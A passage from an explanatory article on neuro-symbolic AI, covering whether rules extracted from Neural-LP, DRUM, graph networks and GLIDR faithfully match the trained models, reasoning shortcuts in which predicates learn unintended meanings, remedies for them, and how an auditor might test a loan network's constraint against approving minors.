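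A faster method extracts rules only for the predictions on one dataset. For each predicted fact, it collects all the paths between the fact's two entities and writes them into a single rule, with inequalities where a chain matches more than once. These rules are sound on every dataset and derive every prediction on the one they came from. Extraction took less than three minutes on each benchmark. The method suits data that rarely change, because new facts can lead to predictions that none of the rules cover. As published, it also includes paths that added almost nothing to the score, so readers can't tell from a rule which conditions mattered.

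Tena Cucala and colleagues also changed the models. Their max-Neural-LP takes the largest contribution where Neural-LP adds contributions up, so a fact's score is the confidence of the strongest matching chain, however often it matches. The model predicts a fact exactly when some matching chain has a confidence above the prediction threshold. If the program uses the same threshold to choose which chains to print as rules, the rules are faithful whatever weights training produces.

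Wang and colleagues made two such versions of DRUM. MMDRUM takes the maximum everywhere. SMDRUM takes it within each sub-model but still adds the sub-models' results, so it can learn rules that combine chains, such as "X is a citizen of Y if X was born in Y and lives in Y". MMDRUM can't learn that rule, and neither version can learn to require two flu cases. Extracting MMDRUM's rules took less than ten seconds on each of the 12 benchmarks. SMDRUM also has faithful rules in theory, but extraction had not finished after three hours in one test with three sub-models and three steps.

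The table gives F1 scores in percent for some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | MMDRUM | SMDRUM | DRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL-995 V1 | 31.9 | 81.4 | 85.4 |
| WN18RR V2 (WordNet) | 61.8 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| FB15k-237 V4 (Freebase) | 57.1 | 56.6 | 58.7 |
| NELL-995 V4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Family | 93.1 | 90.1 | 89.4 |

MMDRUM scored lower than DRUM on nine of the 13 benchmarks, the same on one and higher on three, although two of those three differences were only 0.1 points. On NELL-995 V1, which has the smallest test set, MMDRUM found 19% of the missing facts, while DRUM found 76%. SMDRUM found 70%, so most of the loss came from no longer combining sub-models rather than from no longer counting paths. On WN18RR V2, MMDRUM scored lower because only 57% of its predictions were correct, compared with all of DRUM's.

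On the family data, the simpler MMDRUM found 93% of the missing facts, while DRUM found 83%. Many of the more complex rules that SMDRUM learned from these data were irrelevant, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. They report no spread for their results, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

The version of Neural-LP with faithful rules performed about as well as the original. But its best prediction threshold was usually around 0.00001, while the original's was between 0.001 and 1 on most benchmarks. A faithful program has to include every rule above the threshold, so a threshold of 0.00001 could make the program very long.

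A faithful rule can still be false. For example, one rule from MMDRUM's Freebase models is that whoever won an award for a film produced it. Because the rule is faithful, a reader who notices it knows the model will make the same mistake about any film with an award winner.

### Does training cause the mismatch?

In Neural-LP and DRUM, the architecture makes the mismatch possible and training determines how large it is. The proofs of the theorems use weights set by hand, so they don't involve training. In the flu example, all the weights are 0 or 1, so annealing or rounding them would change nothing. But the mismatch depends on the prediction threshold. If it were 0.5, one flu case would be enough for the model as well as for the printed rule, and the rule would be faithful. Training could produce a model that matches its rules, but it rewards high scores for known facts regardless of how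 many paths contribute to those scores. The low coverage on the benchmarks indicates that trained models usually end up far from their rules.

Training affects the results more for graph neural networks. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* examines R-GCN, a popular design whose weights can be negative. With negative weights, adding a fact can lower an output and cancel a prediction, whereas adding facts never removes a conclusion drawn by a Datalog rule without negation. The researchers verified that no Datalog rule was sound for the networks they trained, even on benchmarks built from rules without negation, although accuracy was often high or nearly perfect.

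Networks of this kind have sound rules if none of their weights are negative, so the architecture alone doesn't explain this result. Gradient descent didn't produce such weights. Repeatedly setting near-zero weights to exactly zero during training yielded more sound rules. Raising the cut-off for "near-zero" increased their number further but lowered accuracy.

*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* excludes negative weights from the start and restricts the scoring function. This function takes the network's numbers for two entities and computes a score for a link between them. Some popular scoring functions can't meet the restriction because they subtract one entity's numbers from the other's. With functions that meet it, performance fell slightly or rose, and the researchers extracted many sound rules. If the network takes the maximum of the values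 of an entity's neighbours, they can also compute an equivalent Datalog program. Networks that add up these values can count, so earlier work on them needed rules with inequalities, as for DRUM.

Both Oxford papers on Neural-LP and DRUM list analysing differentiable inductive logic programming as future work, but nobody appears to have done it yet. Counting paths should be less of a problem in that system, because it takes only the highest value when a rule derives a fact in several ways. However, partial weights can still add up across rules and steps.

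### GLIDR and rules with loops

Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025) also blame path counting for the difficulty of extracting accurate rules from Neural-LP and DRUM. Their system, *GLIDR*, learns rules whose conditions can branch and form loops. For each variable in a rule, it scores every entity in the graph from 0 to 1 by how well the entity fits the conditions. Where several conditions apply, it takes the lowest score. No score can exceed 1, so if a relation has a weight of 1, a second match adds nothing. But a relation with a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.5 for one match and 1 for two, so the number of matches still affects the score when weights are fractional.

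After training, each condition has a probability for each relation that might fill it. Johnson and colleagues tried several ways of turning these probabilities into a definite rule and found that "no single heuristic worked best across all rules". In their main test, they kept the most probable relations until the probabilities added up to 25% and joined them with "or". The table shows the mean reciprocal rank before and after extraction, averaged over ten runs. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a system that always ranks the correct answer first scores 1.

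| Dataset | Trained model | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Kinships (relationships in an Aboriginal community) | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| UMLS (medical terms) | 0.81 | 0.67 |

These figures measure accuracy, not agreement between the rules and the model. According to Johnson and colleagues, the loss depends on how far the weights have converged on single relations.

One extracted rule makes X the niece of Y if X is the niece of some Z, Y is the aunt or uncle of X, and Y is the brother of Z. The rule never applies to aunts, because a brother can't be an aunt. Johnson and colleagues explain that the "aunt or uncle" condition also holds when X is a nephew, so the model added the other two conditions to ensure that X is female.

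Loops in a rule cause a mismatch that remains even when every weight is 0 or 1. GLIDR checks that each candidate for a variable has a suitable partner for each condition, but not that one set of candidates meets all the conditions together. Suppose a rule requires X to know three people who trust one another in a circle, and X knows six people, who form a single circle of six. Each of the six trusts someone and is trusted by someone, so GLIDR treats the condition as met, although no three of them form a circle. A program that applied the printed rule exactly would treat the condition as unmet. For rules without loops, GLIDR's method is exact once every weight is 0 or 1 and the values it computes have stopped changing.

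## Can the rules stay intact while their predicates mean something else?

A rule can describe a network exactly and still mislead its readers, because the neural network determines which inputs each name in the rule applies to. Suppose a system receives two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and must output 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The designers build in this rule, exclusive-or, and training never changes it. The system only has to learn to read the digits, from feedback only on whether the final output is right. Suppose it learns to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

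| Digits in the images | Digits the network reads | Correct output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every output is right and every digit is wrong. Training can't correct the digits, because the error is already zero.

A network can give the right outputs and obey its rules even though its predicates don't have their intended meaning. This is called a reasoning shortcut. It is a failure of symbol grounding, the task of tying a symbol to the thing it should stand for. Papers on shortcuts call the learned predicates "concepts", and concept accuracy measures how often they are right.

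### Pedestrians that count as red lights

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), gives an example with digit addition. The training set has only two examples: images of 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the sum 5. A network can get both right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

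Their other main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car still stops at all the right times, but the system explains that it stopped for a red light. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, with an extra rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on during emergencies even when there are people in the road. A formal proof that the ambulance stops for every "pedestrian" wouldn't prevent this, because the proof would apply only to whatever the predicate detects.

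### Counting the unintended solutions

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning probabilities to the predicates that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training set but differs from the true assignment. Likelihood here is the probability that the system gives to the correct training labels. Longer training can't remove a shortcut, because training optimizes only likelihood and no other assignment has a higher one.

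To count shortcuts, let g be the true values of all the predicates for some input, and let a reading α be a table that maps each g to the values the network outputs. Let β be the rules, which map values to a label. A reading gives the correct label for every training example if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that meet this condition, minus 1 for the intended reading, which always meets it. This count assumes that each input determines the true values and that each combination of values determines one label.

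For exclusive-or with two bits, the count takes a few lines:

1. There are four combinations of true values: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the network looks at both images together, it can report any of the four for each, which makes 4⁴ = 256 readings.
2. The combinations 00 and 11 have the label 0, so the network must report 00 or 11 for each of them. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities.
3. The combinations 01 and 10 have the label 1, which leaves another 4.
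4. In total, 4 × 4 = 16 readings give the right label every time, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

If the system instead applies the same classifier to each image separately, the classifier can read the digits in only four ways: correctly, swapped, always as 0, or always as 1. The last two make every output 0, so the only remaining shortcut is the swap in the table above. With three bits, even the swap fails, because flipping all three changes whether the number of ones is odd.

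When the training data contain every combination of predicate values and the network can learn any reading, n combinations with the same label can be read in nⁿ ways. The total number of readings is the product of these counts over all labels. "Stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" allows 1 × 3³ = 27 readings, because one combination doesn't require stopping and three do. BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes, has 21 predicates, and just its rules for stopping and moving forward allow 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ readings, a number with almost 700 digits.

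The count includes only readings that always treat the same true values the same way. A network can also mix readings, for example by splitting its prediction equally between a pedestrian and a red light. In systems based on probability, such as DeepProbLog, every mixed shortcut is a blend of readings that pass the test, so if only the intended reading passes, there are no mixed shortcuts either.

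### What makes a task ambiguous

Four things affect the count: the rules, the training data, the loss and the design of the network.

Rules cause shortcuts when they give different combinations the same label. If a rule turns two bits into the number 2A + B, each of the four combinations has its own label, so a network with perfect outputs must have read both bits correctly. If the rule is "A or B", three combinations share a label, so a network can confuse them and still output the correct label.

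Missing combinations in the training data cause shortcuts. In the addition example, two more training pairs would determine how the network reads every digit. If two fives have the sum 10, the network must read 5 as 5, and 4 + 5 = 9 then means it must read 4 as 4. If a 5 and a 3 have the sum 8, it must read 3 as 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 then means it must read 2 as 2. But more examples of combinations that are already present don't help, and exclusive-or has shortcuts even with complete data.

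The usual loss depends only on the final label, so it is equally low for every reading of the predicates that gives the correct label. Adding a loss term for the predicates can separate some of these readings.

Reading each input separately with the same classifier can do a lot to preserve the meaning of the predicates. The introduction by Marconato and colleagues presents a theorem by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) for this case. If the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on all have different labels, a low error on labels guarantees a low error on predicates. Sums meet this condition, but exclusive-or doesn't. With sums, if the classifier reads a share p of threes as fives, it will misread both images in about p² of the pairs of threes and output 10 instead of 6. So p can't be much larger than the square root of the error on such pairs. A label error of 1% still allows a predicate error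 of about 10%, and the guarantee weakens with more images per example.

This only works if the input comes in separate pieces, but a street scene is a single picture that contains both the pedestrians and the lights.

### How often networks take shortcuts

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds shortcuts when they exist. They used three-bit exclusive-or and the addition of two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. They trained DeepProbLog, networks with semantic loss, and logic tensor networks from different random starting points until they had 30 of each that were nearly perfect on the labels. When the network read all inputs together, all the exclusive-or networks learned a shortcut. On addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog networks, 82.9% of those with semantic loss and 100% of the logic tensor networks did. When the network read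 each input separately, none of the networks learned a shortcut.

Reading the digits separately was no longer enough when the data were incomplete. In the EvenOdd task, training included only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits: 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, 4 and 8, 1 and 5, 3 and 7, 1 and 9, and 3 and 9, in either order. If the network reads 4 as a, it must read 6 as 10 − a, 8 as 12 − a, 0 as a − 4 and 2 as a − 2 to get the sums right. These are all digits when a is between 4 and 9, so there are six possible readings of the even digits. The odd digits also have six, by the same reasoning, which gives 36 combinations in total.

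One of these readings adds 5 to every digit below 5 and subtracts 5 from the others. Each training pair has one digit of each kind, so the changes cancel out in the sum. For a new pair such as 1 and 2, the network would read 6 and 7 and output 13. It would be right on 50 of the 100 possible pairs and off by 10 on the rest.

The networks scored well on sums and almost zero on digits. With no remedy, the F1 scores (out of 100) for sums were 85.1 for DeepProbLog, 99.3 for semantic loss and 98.1 for logic tensor networks. The table gives the digit scores, averaged over ten runs. The entropy term rewards the network for using all ten digits equally often.

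| Guidance besides the sums | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for the digits 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Digit labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Digit labels, entropy term and reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

In theory, labels for 4 and 9 are enough to determine the meaning of every digit, since they fix a and its counterpart for the odd digits. But two of the three systems misread almost every digit, including 4 and 9. The count covers only perfect solutions, and gradient descent may stop at a poor compromise before reaching one.

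On the real driving scenes, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the predicates. With labels for the predicates, it scored 68.2 on the actions and 60.5 on the predicates. Even a network trained on the predicate labels alone scored only 60.3 on the predicates, because the labels are noisy and the pictures are hard. The drop from about 60 to 39 is therefore a better estimate of the damage from shortcuts than the gap between 39 and 100.

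### Shortcuts as symmetries

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the question as a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for values that obey a list of conditions. Here, the values are the meanings of the network's outputs. If exactly one assignment of meanings obeys the rules for the training data, there are no shortcuts. They mostly study one-to-one assignments, in which no two outputs share a meaning.

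If swapping two meanings, such as 1 and 2, turns one valid assignment into another, at least one of the two assignments must be a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues show that shortcuts can exist even when every swap breaks a rule. For example, three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and two rules require the second to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, counting 0 as one more than 2. Any swap breaks a rule, but the assignments 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 obey both rules because they rotate all three meanings at once. The rules constrain how the outputs relate to each other but not where the counting starts, so a label for any one output removes both shortcuts.

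Other shortcuts arise because the rules fall into unconnected groups. Suppose four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the only rules are that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two also add up to 3. Eight ways to assign the four numbers to the outputs satisfy both rules. Identifying the right one takes two labels, one in each pair, because a label in one pair doesn't determine the order of the other.

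Takemura and colleagues ran their search program on eight tasks from rsbench, a collection that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024 for studying shortcuts. They then removed the shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Outputs fixed to remove all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half (sums of 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
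| EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

The 35 shortcuts for EvenOdd agree with the 36 readings counted above, one of which is the intended reading (the 2023 paper gives 49, which is too many). For Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the repair had to fix every output, which amounts to labelling all the predicates. The two failures are puzzling, because fixing every output should by definition leave only the intended assignment. Takemura and colleagues attribute the failure on SDD-OIA to its weak rules. They used only two to eight made-up examples in the last four tasks, so the real training data may allow fewer shortcuts.

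The search took at most about half a second per task, but it stopped at 10,000 assignments. No method is likely to be fast in every case. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task has any shortcuts is coNP-complete, about as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true, and that counting the shortcuts is even harder.

### When the network learns the rules as well

So far the rules have been fixed and correct. If the network has to learn them together with the predicates, it has many more ways to produce correct outputs for the wrong reasons. In exclusive-or, a network could swap 0 and 1 in the first image only and learn the rule "output 1 if the digits are the same". Both the predicate and the rule would be wrong, but the output would still be correct because the two errors cancel.

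For two bits, learning the rule instead of fixing it raises the number of solutions from 16 to 168. A learned rule can give the label 1 to one, two or three of the four combinations of reported digits. If it gives the label to m of them, there are m² ways to read the two inputs with the label 1 and (4 − m)² ways to read the other two. Four rules have m = 1, six have m = 2 and four have m = 3, so the total is 4 × 9 + 6 × 16 + 4 × 9 = 168. Some of these solutions differ from the intended one only in naming, which matters less when nobody has specified the rule. But each predicate stands for one of the digits or its opposite in only eight of the 168.

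Bortolotti and colleagues studied such joint shortcuts in 2025. According to Takemura and colleagues' summary, removing every joint shortcut that reads its inputs consistently also removes the mixed ones, leaving only the intended solution. Faithful rule extraction doesn't help with joint shortcuts, because an extracted rule such as "stop if the light is red" may describe the network perfectly even if its "red light" predicate responds to anything a car should stop for.

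Joint learning can still succeed. In the tic-tac-toe test, Bizzaro and Daniele's own system learned to read the squares as intended.

### What the remedies rule out

Two-bit exclusive-or allows a rough comparison of the remedies. In every row except the one on separate reading, the network reads both images together.

| Added to training | Readings that still succeed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Digit labels for one of the four combinations | 8 |
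| Reconstruction of the images | 4 |
| The sum of the digits as a second task | 4 |
| One classifier that reads each image separately | 2 |
| Digit labels for all four combinations | 1 |

The most direct remedy is to label the predicates, and enough labels rule out every unintended meaning. In the worst case, this requires labels for every combination of predicate values, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and misread the others. Each added yes-or-no predicate doubles the number of combinations. A large AI model can write the labels, but it will make mistakes. Bad labels also caused trouble on the driving scenes, where many pictures in which the car could turn left had labels that denied the reasons for turning left. Even with full labelling, the network still predicted the predicates for that action poorly.

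A second task helps if it rules out misreadings that the first allows. Marconato and colleagues trained three systems on the digit pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. All three scored about 0 on recognizing the digits when trained only on sums. The sums allow one shortcut, which reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. A network that uses it fails at multiplication, since it would compute 1 × 3 as 0. Training only on products gave digit scores between 38 and 78, partly because 0 × 2 is 0 whatever the network reads for the 2. Training on both tasks gave scores between 98.3 and 99.8.

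It is easy to pick a second task that fails to rule out every shortcut. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, the introduction by Marconato and colleagues shows that asking which digit is larger still leaves one. They recommend asking for products instead, which they say leaves only the intended reading. But neither sums nor products depend on order, so a network could still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. Leaving only the intended reading would require all three tasks, or a pair of digits that links the two examples.

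Designers can sometimes exclude a wrong meaning by adding a rule instead of a task. For example, with a rule that a light can't be red and green at once, the network can't label a pedestrian as a red light when the pedestrian is next to a green light. This works only if an expert notices the ambiguity and some pictures show the conflict. It doesn't work for addition, because the rules of addition are fixed.

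Reconstruction, which needs no labels, trains a second network to redraw the input from the predicates and some extra numbers for style, such as the handwriting. If the first network reads both 0 and 2 as 1, the second lacks the information to draw the right one. This rules out readings that merge different values, as long as the extra numbers don't carry the missing information, but it doesn't rule out one-to-one swaps. The EvenOdd task has such a shortcut, and reconstruction alone left all three systems with digit scores of 0.1 or less. Reconstruction is also hard with complicated pictures.

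Prototypes require fewer labels than full labelling. In a 2025 method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia, each predicate value gets a few labelled examples, and the network classifies a new image by which group of examples it most resembles. If the images for each value form a clearly separate cluster, this reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling does. It works less well for a predicate that has no typical appearance, such as "the road is clear".

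Marconato and colleagues report in their introduction that researchers have tried four remedies on the BDD-OIA driving scenes: predicate labels, prototypes, entropy terms, and guessed labels that the rules allow. None prevented all shortcuts.

Other methods leave the shortcuts in place and try to flag them. If several networks learn the same task from different starting points, some may label a pedestrian correctly while others label it a red light. Averaging their predictions then gives low confidence in both concepts, so a person knows not to rely on either. BEARS (Marconato et al., 2024) builds on this idea. It requires several times as much training, and agreement between the networks doesn't prove that they learned the intended concepts, because they may all have found the same shortcut.

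A single network often can't represent this uncertainty. If the correct exclusive-or output is 1 but the network can't determine which image shows the 1, it should assign a probability of one half to "0, 1" and one half to "1, 0". Most systems treat the predicates as independent, so their best approximation is to give each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1. That spreads the probability evenly over all four combinations and makes the correct output only 50% likely. Training therefore pushes the network toward one of the two readings, whether or not it is the right one.

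Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, write the rules as a matrix in which each entry belongs to one atom, so an error can be traced directly to the neural output that caused it. They report that this greatly reduces shortcuts compared with earlier methods, including cases of vacuous satisfaction. One of their tests, the Half task, contains only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network can get these sums right by reading 2, 3 and 4 correctly, but also by reading them as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2.

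But their program for this task assigns each sum a specific pair of digits instead of stating the rules of addition. For example, if the sum is 5, the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3. These rules exclude both shortcuts before training starts because they specify the digits in each image. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this extra information and not from the matrix. The approach would be hard to repeat on ordinary addition, where a sum of 5 can come from six different pairs.

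### When a predicate can drift

A predicate that starts as an untrained network has no meaning for training to change. Its meaning can drift if someone first trains it on labelled images, or takes it from another system, and then continues training with rules and final labels. If the predicate is right and fully confident on every training image, the predicted final labels are also right and gradient descent has nothing to correct. A good starting point therefore protects against shortcuts even in exclusive-or, where reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would fit the final labels equally well.

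The protection is weaker when the predicate is uncertain. Suppose a picture shows a pedestrian and no red light, and a pretrained network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.3 and "red light" 0.1. If the system treats the two as independent, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37, when it should be 1. Training can increase it by raising the probability of either predicate. The gradient of the stopping probability is 0.9 with respect to "pedestrian" and 0.7 with respect to "red light", so "red light" also moves towards including pedestrians. If the network had given "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, the gradient for "red light" would be only 0.1.

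Conflicts between the final labels and the predicates' meanings can also cause drift. On the driving scenes, Marconato and colleagues trained one network on the predicate labels, froze it and used the rules to work out the actions. It scored 64.8 on the actions, compared with 71.4 for the network whose predicates were free to change. The second network didn't start from the first, so the comparison doesn't measure drift directly. But it suggests that unfreezing the predicates and training them on actions would tend to push them away from their labels.

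Learning new tasks can also change what a predicate means. If engineers later add a rule that cars stop at stop signs, the predicate "red light" may come to include stop signs. One way to counter this is rehearsal, in which the predicates are repeatedly checked against their earlier meanings while the network learns the new task.

Designers can measure drift by testing each predicate on held-out labelled images before and after training. The images have to include cases that would expose likely confusions, such as pedestrians at a green light, because a "red light" predicate that also responds to pedestrians makes no mistakes on streets without people.

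## What can an auditor conclude from a readable rule?

Suppose a bank uses a neuro-symbolic network to decide on small loans, and an auditor has to find out whether the trained network obeys one of its constraints, "no loan to an applicant under 18". The network computes three predicates: "adult" from a scanned identity card, "enough income" from bank statements and "no unpaid debts" from a credit report. An "and" gate joins them into "approve".

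As written, the rule makes it impossible for a minor to get a loan. But this is true of the trained network only if the gate still computes "and", training hasn't weakened the constraint, and "adult" is true only of adults. If the bank gives the auditor rules it extracted after training, those rules also have to match the network.

### Testing the gate without the bank's records

Suppose the designers built the gate with KBANN's recipe, so it starts with weights of 4 and a threshold of 10. The training data come from past loans, all made to adults, so "adult" is always 1. Lowering its weight then has the same effect on every training example as raising the threshold by the same amount, and gradient descent does both. The weights might end up at 2.5 for "adult" and 6 for each of the other two inputs, with a threshold of 11.5.

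| Applicant | Sum before training (threshold 10) | Sum after training (threshold 11.5) | Trained gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, both other conditions true | 12 | 14.5 | approves |
| Adult, one other condition true | 8 | 8.5 | refuses |
| Adult, neither true | 4 | 2.5 | refuses |
| Minor, both other conditions true | 8 | 12 | approves |
| Minor, one other condition true | 4 | 6 | refuses |
| Minor, neither true | 0 | 0 | refuses |

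The gate makes the same decisions about adults as before, with more confident outputs for the first two rows (0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.88 and 0.12). But it now approves minors with enough income and no debts. An auditor can't detect this from the bank's records, because they contain no minors.

The auditor therefore has to set the gate's inputs by hand. If no weight is negative, four checks are enough, one with all three conditions true and three with a single condition false. Here, the check with only "adult" false exposes the fault.

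A gate that passes all four checks can still give the wrong answer when an input is a fraction. For example, a gate with weights of 4 and a threshold of 9 passes, but it approves a minor whose "adult" value is 0.3 if the other two conditions hold, because 8 + 1.2 = 9.2. The auditor also has to check every other route to "approve", such as a separate rule for existing customers or links that training added.

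### Is the constraint still in force?

In a logical neural network (LNN), the constraint would be a separate formula, "if the applicant is under 18, the loan is not approved". If the formula's lower bound is 1 and the applicant is certainly 17, the upper bound of "approved" is 0. If training has reduced the formula's lower bound to 0.5, the upper bound of "approved" is 0.5, which counts as unknown. The auditor can read the formula's bound and check in the training settings whether the designers kept it fixed.

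A bound of 1 means that the network still treats the constraint as true, but another formula may contradict it. Suppose the knowledge base also contains a rule that existing customers with enough income get a loan. For a 17-year-old customer with enough income, the lower bound of "approved" is 1 and the upper bound is 0. The network registers a contradiction, but if the bank's software uses only the lower bound, it pays out the loan. So the auditor needs to know how the software handles contradictions.

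A logic tensor network has a satisfaction level instead of such a bound, and that level can hide exceptions. If 20 of 10,000 applicants are minors and the network approves all 20, "no minor gets a loan" still has a level of about 0.96 with the usual average (p = 2). The auditor should ask how many minors were in the data and how many the network approved. Exceptions are easier to find in an LNN because, in Riegel and colleagues' design, a "for all" formula takes the bounds of the case with the lowest upper bound.

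Neither number guarantees what will happen to the next applicant. To get a guarantee, the auditor can run a verifier, or the bank can add a check on the output that compares the recorded birth date with today's date and refuses the loan if the applicant is too young. The check still depends on a correct birth date and on a formal rule that covers everything the bank means by it. For example, a check that looks only at the first person on a joint application would miss a 17-year-old listed second.

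When nobody can certify the whole system, Marra and colleagues suggest fallbacks such as limits on the probability of a violation, certificates for separate components, and guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions. They consider it an open problem to determine when guarantees for the components extend to the complete system. For the loan constraint, the auditor can at least test the whole path by submitting individual and joint applications from fictitious 17-year-olds and following them until the software pays out or refuses.

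### Does "adult" mean adult?

If "adult" is calculated from a typed birth date, training can't change the calculation. If a neural network reads it from a scanned card, the auditor needs to test the network on cards from people whose age is known.

The sample has to separate age from whatever else the network might have learned. If the issuer uses a different card layout for minors, a network that responds to the layout would be right about most people but wrong about a 19-year-old who still has a minor's card and a 17-year-old with a foreign passport. The sample needs enough cases like these.

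The auditor also needs to test enough minors. If the network misread 1% of minors as adults, it would still classify all 300 correctly in about 5% of such tests, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 300 minors without an error indicate, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 minors. A random sample of 3,000 applications would include too few, only about six if one applicant in 500 is a minor.

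The result applies to people and documents like those in the sample. It may not hold for forged cards or for a card design that the issuer introduces next year.

### Do the extracted rules match the network?

Suppose a bank's network learned its own rules, and the bank gives an auditor a list of them. Every rule for "approve" on the list includes the condition "adult". The auditor can conclude that the network never approves loans to minors if the list is complete, meaning that the rules derive every approval the network makes. If the list is incomplete, the network may approve minors for reasons that aren't on it.

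Soundness matters when the bank tells an applicant that people who meet certain conditions get a loan, because the network then has to approve everyone who meets them. Wang and colleagues prove that a high enough extraction threshold makes the rules from DRUM sound, so those rules could support such a statement. But they may still be incomplete, so an auditor could not rely on them to show that something never happens.

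The simplest test is to run the rules and the network on the same new applications and count the cases where they disagree, rather than compare their overall accuracy. As with the predicate, the sample needs many minors, including some who meet all the other conditions.

For some restricted designs, an auditor can rely on a proof that the rules match the model instead of a comparison on sample data. Wang and colleagues point out that many papers claim only informally that rules "approximate" or "explain" a model, sometimes supporting the claim with a comparison on data. They argue that formal assurance becomes critical when people use the rules in safety-critical settings or to meet a legal duty to explain. A bank with a proof would know that the rules also match the model on next year's applications, which a comparison on a sample can't guarantee.

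### Changing a rule to see what happens

An auditor can also test whether the readable rule has any effect on decisions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of methods for reverse-engineering ordinary networks, gives the principle behind such a test. If an internal part causes a behaviour, changing that part should change the behaviour predictably.

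For the loan network, the auditor could remove the condition "adult" by setting its value to 1 for every applicant, without retraining. The auditor would first write down the expected result, then compare the decisions made with and without the condition on a fixed set of applications. This set should include minors who meet the other two conditions.

| Decisions that change | Likely explanation |
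|---|---|
| Only these minors go from refused to approved | The condition was blocking them, as written |
| Nobody's decision changes | The condition has no effect, or something else blocks the same people |
| Some adults also go from refused to approved | The network had wrongly classified them as minors |

The drifted gate from the first test would fail, because it approves these minors even before the edit. The third result shows which people the predicate misclassifies. If they all have the old card layout, the auditor knows to investigate that layout.

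The test doesn't suit every system. DeepProbLog runs its rules on every input, so an edit takes effect immediately. In a logic tensor network, the formulas are only part of the training objective, so deleting one after training changes nothing. The designers could retrain the network without the formula and compare the two versions, but retraining can change other decisions as well.

Marra and colleagues describe a similar operation on a single case. A person who sees that the system has misread a symbol can correct the reading and rerun the rules to recompute the decision. Developers can also use such corrections to fine-tune the network so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

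Fine-tuning is a form of training, however, so the auditor has to repeat the tests afterwards. A proof about a network applies only to the weights it had at the time, and even a small update can push a gate across its boundary. Repeating the gate checks takes almost no time. The auditor can also reuse the labelled cards, unless the bank has trained the network on them, in which case good results may only show that the network has memorised them.

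### What three groups of researchers say about auditing

Riegel and colleagues write that people can audit an LNN "by examining the chain of inferences computed for a given query". For a refused applicant, the chain might run from "under 18", through the constraint, to "not approved", with the bounds at each step. They suggest that LNNs could replace two older and simpler methods, decision trees and logistic regression, where a system has to be explainable. In their main experiments, the basic facts came from a database or a written problem. They left networks that mix logical and ordinary neural parts to future work.

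Marra and colleagues accept much of this. They consider neuro-symbolic models typically interpretable by design if the reasoning isn't too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. They also see an advantage in keeping the rules as a separate component, because a person can then follow the reasoning behind each prediction. But they add that such explanations "do not by themselves explain how the neural component produced its symbols". In the loan example, the chain of reasoning looks the same whether the network has read the birth date or recognised the card's layout.

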